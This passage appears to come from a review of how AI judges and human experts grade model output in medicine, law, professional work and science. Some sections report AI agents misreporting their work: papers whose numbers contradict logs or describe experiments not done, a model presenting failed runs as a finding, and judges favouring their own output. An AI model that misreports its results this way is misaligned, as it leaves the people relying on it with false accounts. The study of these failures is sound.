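Two judges can also agree with doctors about equally well and still give different scores. Gemma-4-31B's agreement with doctors, measured by macro-F1, was almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but it gave gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1. On the hardest 1,000 conversations, the difference was 11.6 points. Some of the gap may come from differences in how gpt-oss-120b generated its replies. Because scores can depend on the judge, *MeditronFO* compares only candidates graded by the same judge.

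A newer judge does not necessarily agree more with doctors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge designed to match doctors' verdicts. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 candidate models. Most of the judges in earlier sections were too lenient, but here the stricter judge, GPT-5.1, departed from the doctors' standard.

### Writing the expert's knowledge into the rubric

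A good rubric narrows the capability gap much as a reference answer does in mathematics. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether to keep taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A judge that does not know about this risk could easily pass a reply that says yes. If a doctor has included the criterion "tells the patient to stop taking isotretinoin" in the rubric, the judge can check whether the reply does so without knowing about the risk.

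Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much this helps weaker judges. They used 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a convincing false one. Three judges of increasing capability, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1, scored both answers with three kinds of rubric. The first was a general rubric for all questions, the second had broad criteria for each question, and the third listed specific facts the answer should contain.

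Results under the general rubric depended heavily on which judge applied it. The differences between judges shrank as the rubrics became more specific. This supports using weak judges if the rubric contains the facts they lack.

The rubrics' accuracy depended heavily on the criteria that checked specific facts. The researchers measured how reliably the correct answer outscored the false one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the false answers that were hardest to detect, the most specific rubrics scored 0.792. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered this to 0.662, mainly because the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

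The language model that wrote the specific rubrics had access to the background knowledge behind the correct answers. The rubrics should therefore have been unusually good at exposing these false answers, but the judges still missed some.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error. Consider an invented rubric for a question about an adult with a fever:

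| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol | +5 |
| Recommends drinking plenty of fluids | +3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +7 |
| Recommends antibiotics without a diagnosis | −6 |

A reply that meets the first three criteria and doesn't recommend antibiotics earns all 15 points, even if it gives a dose of paracetamol that would kill the patient. A more capable judge would give the same score if it followed the rubric exactly. It might detect the dangerous dose if it were grading the reply as a whole, but this rubric has no criterion that covers it.

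Farrow and colleagues looked for such gaps in HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and another model then planted one error in each answer without using the rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies, missed emergencies and treatments unsafe for the patient. The altered answers often received the same score as the originals. In one example, an answer with a dose 100 times too high scored the same as the safe one.

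The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the altered fact directly. They did worse when the error was an addition the rubric's writer had no reason to expect, such as an unsupported second diagnosis. About 30% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* described content to avoid, but penalizing bad advice doesn't solve this problem because someone still has to anticipate it.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked whether the planted errors mattered. Two of them reviewed each of 117 pairs of answers, and in 80.3% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance if each said yes 80% of the time. Both thought the error mattered in about 76 pairs. Most of the errors were probably serious, but these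 reviews are weak evidence about which ones were.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but only for the types someone had thought to include. Checking the answers against retrieved sources caught some errors that the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since o3's original answers can also contain mistakes.

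The choice of criteria can also be arbitrary. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its doctors chose and weighted the criteria without recording the medical evidence for them. Two conversations about the same illness could therefore be graded to different standards. *GAPS* instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to trace, but the guidelines still can't cover every mistake a candidate might make.

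Researchers have since used detailed rubrics to grade research papers and work in many other occupations, where the same problem can arise.

### Ten headache specialists

Experts who apply a rubric themselves can also report what it leaves out. In the study by Lozano and colleagues, ten doctors who specialize in headaches graded one another's summaries on ten clinical questions, along with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The doctors had an average of almost 22 years' experience since medical school, and their summaries were 200 to 300 words long. The AI models worked from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

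The 200 evaluations took more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes each. The reviewers started the scores for correctness, completeness and conciseness at 10 and deducted one point for every flaw. They rated usefulness separately, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Summary written by | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
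| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, and the two were almost identical on correctness. But the reviewers preferred the specialist's summary to all three AI summaries in 26 of 50 comparisons, so the flaw counts didn't measure everything they valued.

Their comments help explain the difference. They praised summaries that gave useful doses, cited the most important trials and guidelines, and drew the evidence together as a clinician would. Some valued a colleague's judgement on a disputed treatment even when it had no reference. They disliked summaries that listed findings one after another or stayed too close to the wording of the abstracts. One reviewer wrote that the metrics were useful only up to a point.

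The reviewers correctly picked the human-written summary from a set of four 32 times out of 50 (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 18 wrong choices, nine were Sonnet's summaries, seven were GPT-4o's and two were Llama's. One giveaway was an AI summary's description of itself as a systematic review. Typing errors also made reviewers suspect a human writer.

The reviewers often recognised a colleague's work, so their preference may partly have been for human writing itself. But they did not always prefer the summary they thought a human had written. One reviewer correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

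The AI summaries date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The study also had no AI judge. An AI judge that applied the same rubric perfectly would have scored the specialists and Sonnet almost equally on correctness, completeness and conciseness, and could not have recorded most of the qualities that the specialists praised.

### What judges miss in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compares, LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher for narrow tasks with clear rubrics. Agreement reached 89% when judges checked the facts in hospital summaries one statement at a time, but was 73% for mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective.

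The way agreement with experts is measured can greatly change the result. In one study, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is very lenient because either verdict counts as correct when experts disagree.

The review describes several kinds of error that an average can hide:

- Judges mistook fluent writing for accuracy, clear organisation for completeness and a confident tone for expertise.
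- When checking diagnosis codes, they confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the candidate look more accurate than it was.
- Some judges invented flaws or misdescribed the answer they were grading. A prototype built on GPT-4o changed the matching problem it was supposed to check and then solved the new one.
- Judges sometimes failed to detect invented facts in clinical summaries. In one study, some of their scores tracked the experts' less closely than an automatic measure of similarity in wording did.

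Many of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, but a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, also had trouble with altered material. It agreed well with experts when it checked ordinary medical concepts (kappa = 0.78), but its kappa fell to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. In one study, judges were less accurate and more expensive in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English.

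A specific rubric should reduce some of these errors, but it can't help a judge that misreads the reply.

### Legal briefs

*BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that an AI judge can be more reliable than the people hired to check it. The study collected briefs filed with the US Supreme Court, in which lawyers set out their arguments in sections, each with a heading that states its argument in a sentence or so. The models being tested had to write a heading for a section, or supply one that was missing from a brief's table of contents. The judge, o3-mini, rated the headings from 1 to 5 using detailed instructions based on guides to legal writing.

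The researchers recruited assessors through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The assessors worked in legal roles, had degrees in administration and law, and had passed a short test in which they chose the right heading for a gap in a brief. In the main comparison, three of them rated ten headings for each task, using the same instructions as the judge.

The assessors often disagreed. The average variance of their ratings was 1.43 for the section headings and 1.22 for the missing headings, so ratings of the same heading typically differed by more than a point. Some gave reasons that could have applied to almost any text. One criticised a heading for being short and unlikely to attract readers. The researchers also suspected that some assessors were using AI tools.

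There was no consensus to compare the judge against, so one of the study's authors, who has a legal background, reviewed every assessment and rated its fairness from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Assessor | Section headings | Missing headings |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Person 2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Person 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| o3-mini | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The researchers shuffled the assessments and paraphrased the reasons so that the reviewer could not easily recognise the judge by its style. This was sensible, but the design still had serious weaknesses.

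There was only one reviewer, so nobody knows whether another lawyer would have agreed. The reviewer was also an author and had an interest in the outcome, because the study depended on the judge. The research team had written the judge's instructions, so a judge that followed them closely would seem fair to someone who shared the team's view of a good heading.

The reviewer rated explanations as well as scores. A language model can produce a detailed justification for almost any score, and paraphrasing would not remove all of that detail. A better test would measure which scores came closest to those of several independent lawyers who had rated the headings before seeing anyone else's assessment.

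The judge's lead over the best person, 0.4 points for section headings and 0.6 for missing ones, is also uncertain because each task had only ten headings. The result is stronger evidence that the other two people were unreliable than that o3-mini matches a good lawyer. The assessors earned an average of $13.70 an hour, a rate that few lawyers who write Supreme Court briefs would accept.

The reviewer looked more closely at the judge's ratings and found that headings rated 4 or 5 were clearly better than those rated 3 or below, because they named specific legal principles and stated an argument. But the difference between a 4 and a 5 was sometimes arbitrary. Two models wrote the same heading, "The Plan and Its Districts Violate the Equal Protection Clause", and the judge gave one a 4 and the other a 5.

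This matters because the study's most striking result depends on the judge's scores. Before the researchers filtered out weak examples, the judge gave the lawyers' own section headings an average of 3.4 and GPT-4o's up to 4.3. OpenAI developed both the judge and GPT-4o, so self-preference could have contributed to the gap. But in an earlier round, human assessors also preferred GPT-4o's headings, without knowing that some headings came from AI. On headings with three human ratings, they gave GPT-4o an average of 3.77 and the lawyers 3.39, a wider gap than the judge's 3.62 and 3.47.

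## Practitioners grading professional work

Much professional work comes as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a set of engineering drawings, and another professional may need an hour or more to assess it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and three other companies on work of this kind. Their experts compared whole pieces of work and decided which was better, unlike the doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics.

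### Choosing the occupations and the experts

GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. This left 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing, journalism and engineering.

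Experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks.

The experts based the tasks on work they had done in their jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. Reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks about five times on average. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

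The tasks leave out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential information or conversations with colleagues. This makes them less like a real job but easier to grade, because the grader can read everything the candidate had to work with.

### An hour for each comparison

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts from the relevant occupation grade the models' work on them. The experts saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and commented on them. The main measure was how often a model's work beat or tied with the professional's.

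Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model would take one expert roughly a year of full-time work. This helps explain why OpenAI wanted an automated grader.

The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who distrusted AI could have marked such work down.

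The best candidate, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. These scores are out of date because developers have since released much better models.

A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. OpenAI asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to the professional's. They most often rated it usable but not as good. In about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they judged it better than the professional's. One expert's preference is therefore weak evidence about one piece of work, which is why three experts graded each attempt.

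### OpenAI's automated grader

The automated grader was based on GPT-5 and made the same comparisons as the experts. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a number: 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement = 1 − |first grader's verdict − second grader's verdict|

so a grader that calls a tie when an expert sees a winner gets half credit. The automated grader's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, and the experts' average agreement with each other was 70.8%.

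Random guessing would score 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that and the automated grader 15.7, so the five-point gap between them is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

Even a coin toss is too low a baseline, because the experts usually preferred the professional's work. The last column gives rough estimates based on the paper's win rates for four OpenAI models. It shows how often a grader would agree with an expert, ignoring ties, if it always chose the professional's work without opening any files.

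| Candidate | Win rate against the professional | Agreement if the grader always picks the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% |

This useless grader would average 71%, more than the real one. The comparison is loose, since the real grader's average also includes models from other companies, and ties could lower the 71% somewhat. But it shows that 66% agreement alone isn't evidence of good judgement. Leniency inflates a judge's agreement rate in the same way when few outputs are faulty.

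Averaging over candidates also hides how agreement changes as the candidates get better. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the least capable models, both among the experts and between the experts and the automated grader. Weak work is easier to tell from a professional's and is seldom preferred to it. As models approach the professional standard, the experts agree with each other less often.

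The automated grader also agreed with the experts less often on capable models from OpenAI, its own developer. On other companies' models, its rate of agreement with the experts was closer to the experts' rate of agreement with each other. Model strength can't fully explain this difference, because the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, came from Anthropic. The paper suggests self-preference as a cause, but agreement rates alone can't confirm it, because a grader that was too hard on OpenAI's models would also disagree with the experts more often. Comparing the win rates that the grader and the experts gave each model would show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.

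The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader often failed on them or was likely to be unreliable. It had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech. It also lacked some fonts, so a document could look different to it than to a client. These are unusual information gaps because the grader had the right file but couldn't see or hear it as a person would. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental tool and still recommends human experts.

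### Epoch's staff grade their own kind of work

Even an experienced outsider may not know what a particular employer would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoided this problem by testing models on its own work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

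Each score was the share of rubric items that the work met, and the items were those Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each, which Hong and colleagues count as failure. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mostly the easier items.

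One of the errors shows what a grader has to know. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. A judge that read only the write-up would take this for a clear quantitative result. Someone who had run such experiments would be more likely to suspect the setup and check the budget.

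*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round on November 17 with newer versions of the leading models. Staff again graded the work by hand, and none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

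GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks. Fable's score of 174 on that index was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief* in November. Most benchmark tasks are easy to grade automatically, so a model can do well on them and still lack skills that only a person would look for.

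The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks. If the new round had 11 tasks, like the first, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. On those assumptions, Fable is probably better at Epoch's work, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

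The choice of tasks also makes it less surprising that no model passed one. Before the October results came out, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The scores therefore cover work that models could not yet do, at one small organisation with its own standards. They give little indication of how much of the organisation's total work models could take over.

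The November study also found that the models judged this work poorly, because they preferred their own output to better human work. They may have been responding to style rather than favouring themselves. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still crammed too much information into a chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. A model that rates fuller charts more highly would prefer the cluttered one, whoever drew it.

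### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge can also prefer its own work because that work is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to simple tests that count how often a model chooses its own text over another model's. A strong model should win most of those comparisons even when the judge is fair.

Measuring this bias requires a separate standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses trusted "gold" judgments. It subtracts them from the scores a judge gives its own answers and treats the difference as self-preference. Getting enough trustworthy judgments is difficult.

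Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked at pairs of answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models each answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 points apart.

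Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted a preference for its own answer only if it chose that answer both times. This prevents a tendency to choose the first answer from being mistaken for self-preference.

A completely fair judge might still not choose its own answer in half the pairs, because it may change its mind when the order changes. The researchers therefore had each model judge pairs of equally good answers by two other models. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. Then

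self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer − share of pairs in which it chose the target

A positive result means the judge favours its own answers over other models' answers, and a negative one means the reverse. The table gives the results for eight of the 20 judges. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Judge | Chose its own answer, % | Chose the target, % | Self-preference, points |
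|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3 | 33.7 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference either way. A developer therefore can't assume which answers a judge will favour.

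This does not fit an explanation that Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) gives for the bias. On that account, a model gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, and it finds its own text especially predictable. Familiarity may well contribute, but if it were the main cause, nearly all the models should have favoured themselves.

### How far to trust the measurement

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the second share removes a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, but their formula does not seem to do this. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so a judge that always chooses the longer answer will choose the target in half the pairs, as will one that always chooses the shorter. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still choose its own unusually often. The subtraction corrects for how often the judge changes its choice when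 the order of the answers changes.

A judge that favours its own style gives itself an unfair advantage whether or not it recognises the text as its own, so the cause of the bias may not matter much to a developer comparing candidates. But the cause does affect the remedy, because hiding the author's identity can't help if the judge is responding to style.

The paired answers may also not have been equally good. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the difference the researchers allowed between two "equal" answers. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. Gemini may also be biased towards the two Gemma models among the 20, since Google develops both families.

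As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic method on whether two answers were equal 79.8% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the method may do better on ordinary ones. They report that the main conclusions held when they varied the permitted difference from 0 to 0.75 points. The largest biases are unlikely to be accidents, but the small ones could reflect differences in quality that GPT-5 and Gemini missed.

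### Why a stronger judge may not be fairer

Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points, while its predecessor of the same size, DeepSeek-V3-0324, was almost neutral. Llama 3.3 70B was much more biased against itself than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Part of this pattern comes from the way the researchers measured bias. Llama 3.2 3B scored close to zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders. It was too inconsistent to show a preference, so its low score doesn't mean it was fair. A more consistent judge has more room to show a bias. The results therefore don't prove that greater capability causes self-preference, but they do show that greater capability doesn't remove it.

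The researchers therefore tested competence separately. They showed each judge 100 pairs of answers in which one had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and counted the judge as competent if it chose the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time. They call a competent judge that strongly favours itself "Machiavellian", although nothing in the experiment shows an intention to cheat. Such a judge can reliably reject bad work and still rank good work misleadingly.

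A bias that affects only close comparisons is a serious problem at the top of a leaderboard, where candidates are close together. It can also affect most comparisons in a more varied group. In this one, between 53% and 73% of each model's answers counted as equal to the other models' answers to the same requests. That share may be inflated if GPT-5 and Gemini gave nearly everything a high score, as other judges have done when they had no reference answer.

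Replacing a weak judge with the strongest model available can narrow a capability gap, but that model may also be one of the leading candidates being graded. The simplest precaution is to exclude a judge's verdicts on its own output, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared summaries. This works whether the judge favours or penalises its own output, but it does not remove a bias towards related models. According to Tech Times, a model trained on text written by the judge, or by a model related to it, can pick up a style that the judge rewards. Companies seldom disclose enough about their training data for an outsider to rule this out.

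Asking judges about one quality at a time can also reduce bias. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges decide which answer was better on each of five qualities, including relevance and accuracy, and the answer that won on most of them was the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat favouring itself by about 21 points.

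Neither precaution addresses the problem that Epoch found, because all the answers in this experiment came from models. Benchmarks such as GDPval compare models with people, and an automated grader that overrates AI writing in general would raise every model's win rate against the professionals. Switching to a judge from another company would not help if that judge also overrated AI writing. Some judges do not, and those in Liu and colleagues' study preferred human summaries at least as often as people did. A developer would have to test the judge on the kind of work being graded, using pairs in which an expert has already found the human's version better.

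## Scientists judging follow-ups to their own papers

GDPval's experts could compare a model's work with a professional's finished version, but an unanswered research question has no such version, and few people know enough to say what a good answer would look like. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists whose own papers had raised such questions. Ten of them said in advance what a follow-up to their work would have to achieve, and an AI judge then checked whether papers by AI agents had achieved it. Like the fiction writers who graded summaries of their own stories, these scientists wrote the source material, but they did most of their work before there was anything to grade.

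### Conditions set in advance

Nearly all the source papers came from US Department of Energy laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Sandia. They covered quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published and that would be worth publishing if done well. All the experiments could run on a computer. For some proposals, the goal was to beat an existing method on a known measure. About half were more exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent also had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

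Claude Opus 5 turned each scientist's proposal into a task description and two rubrics. One rubric covers the files the agent must deliver and the scientific results it must reach. The other covers integrity faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as results that don't match the experiment logs. The scientists edited these drafts line by line and made 112 changes. The agents could read all the grading conditions before they started.

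### From a proposal to a rubric

One source paper was about X-ray experiments in which an algorithm chooses where to measure next and estimates the rest of the picture from the points already measured. Its author proposed developing a new method for choosing points that would reconstruct test functions faster than two existing methods, SMART and gSMART. The draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which a strict judge could take to mean all five and a lenient one might take to mean three. The edited version requires a substantial speed-up on at least four.

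The rubric also defines a substantial speed-up. If SMART's error is 10% and gSMART's is 8% after 200 measurements, the new method must reach 8% within 100. For most of the measurement budgets tested, its error must also be at least one standard deviation below that of both older methods, which makes it harder to pass by luck. The judge checks each function separately and counts the successes. Like the doctors' rubrics for health advice, this one supplies expert knowledge that the judge may lack.

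The draft for this task also wrongly treated a software library called gpCAM as including SMART and gSMART, when it supplies only the components needed to build them. A plasma-physics rubric included a check that the paper reported all its "seeds", and the edited version specifies random-number generator seeds, not seed lasers. A quantum-computing rubric required counts of three kinds of logic gate, although the software for that task counts a different kind. A judge who applied the uncorrected rubrics perfectly could still have graded the wrong thing.

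Not all the edits made the tasks harder. Several made required extensions optional, and others only corrected wording. The edits were also unevenly spread. The follow-up to a paper on simulating plasma waves received 31 of the 112 edits, while another task received only one, which removed a mention of trapped-ion hardware. A task with few edits may have had a good first draft, or its scientist may have read it less closely.

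### What the agents produced

Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds to improve unfinished work. The 135 papers took 1,943 hours to write, or about 14 hours each.

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, using the paper, the code and the logs. A condition counted as met only if it received the highest rating in at least three of the four gradings. A submission had to meet every condition in both rubrics to be valid, and none did.

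| Agent's model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
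| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The integrity check failed 114 papers. The judge found that 90 did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the logs, and 68 described work the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results. On the other rubric, 128 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments ran, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

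Many of the false numbers in the 114 papers that Lee and colleagues call dishonest were probably real results in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

A grader can easily miss this kind of error. A check that only searches the agent's files for each reported value would approve 87 to 95% of the misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the experiment it came from. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims that the program certified. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct claims than the program did, but accepted about three times as many misplaced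 numbers. One weakness of the program is that people could also trace most of the claims it declined to certify.

### A rule that magnifies the judge's errors

Requiring a paper to meet every condition lets the judge's small mistakes accumulate, as they did when a summary of a novel passed only if every segment passed. Grading each paper four times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the judge recognises a met condition 95% of the time, with independent errors, requiring three passes out of four raises that figure to 98.6%. The judge would still mark a paper that meets all 50 of its conditions as failing at least one about half the time.

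Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to explain why all 135 submissions failed. Even the best agent missed 16% of the conditions on deliverables and scientific results, and most missed far more. But the rule could obscure the difference between a nearly adequate submission and a hopeless one. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientific success conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed on four of its 15 papers, while five agents passed on none.

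### Checking the judge against the scientists

To test the grading, the researchers sent each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups, one each by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The follow-ups were anonymous and in random order, so the scientists knew that AI had written them but not which agent wrote each one. The scientists then said whether each follow-up had achieved the proposed goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and whether it came anywhere near their own paper in quality or impact.

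The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. For each one, they checked whether the rubric had an item on it and, if so, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Question | Scientists' criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
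| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grading missed 29 major weaknesses that the scientists identified. For 21 of them, the rubric addressed the point but the judge disagreed with the scientist. The other eight had no matching rubric item, so adding more items would solve only a small part of the problem.

In one disagreement, the scientist complained that a follow-up about modelling the forces between atoms summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and the judge gave both a good rating because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist did not dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but the judge missed that the comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did.

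Some criticisms would be hard to turn into conditions. One scientist wrote that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics can check a scientist's minimum requirements, but that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

The perfect agreement on the first question is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it looks. The judge had found that every paper by these three agents fell short of the success conditions, and a judge that failed everything would have agreed with the scientists just as often. Because the researchers compared only criticisms, the test resembles measuring the true negative rate without the true positive rate. The judge did pass between 67% and 75% of these agents' conditions on deliverables and scientific results, but nobody checked whether the scientists would have passed the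 same ones or accepted some that the judge failed.

The scientists had also helped set the conditions behind the grades they checked. Their checks are a good test of whether the judge applied their standards, but another specialist might have wanted different standards. The researchers do not report how often two scientists would agree about the same follow-up.

### When the judge is also the best candidate

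GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the candidate with the highest scores. It could have favoured its own papers, or missed their errors because it had made the same mistakes when writing them. Either problem could have widened its lead over the other agents, but wouldn't explain why every paper failed. The scientists read none of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so their check can't show whether either problem occurred. It also can't show how well a judge grades a stronger candidate, because all three agents they assessed scored lower than GPT-6 Astra.

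The researchers chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge after comparing it with Claude Opus 5.5. Each model graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude did so for 57.7%.

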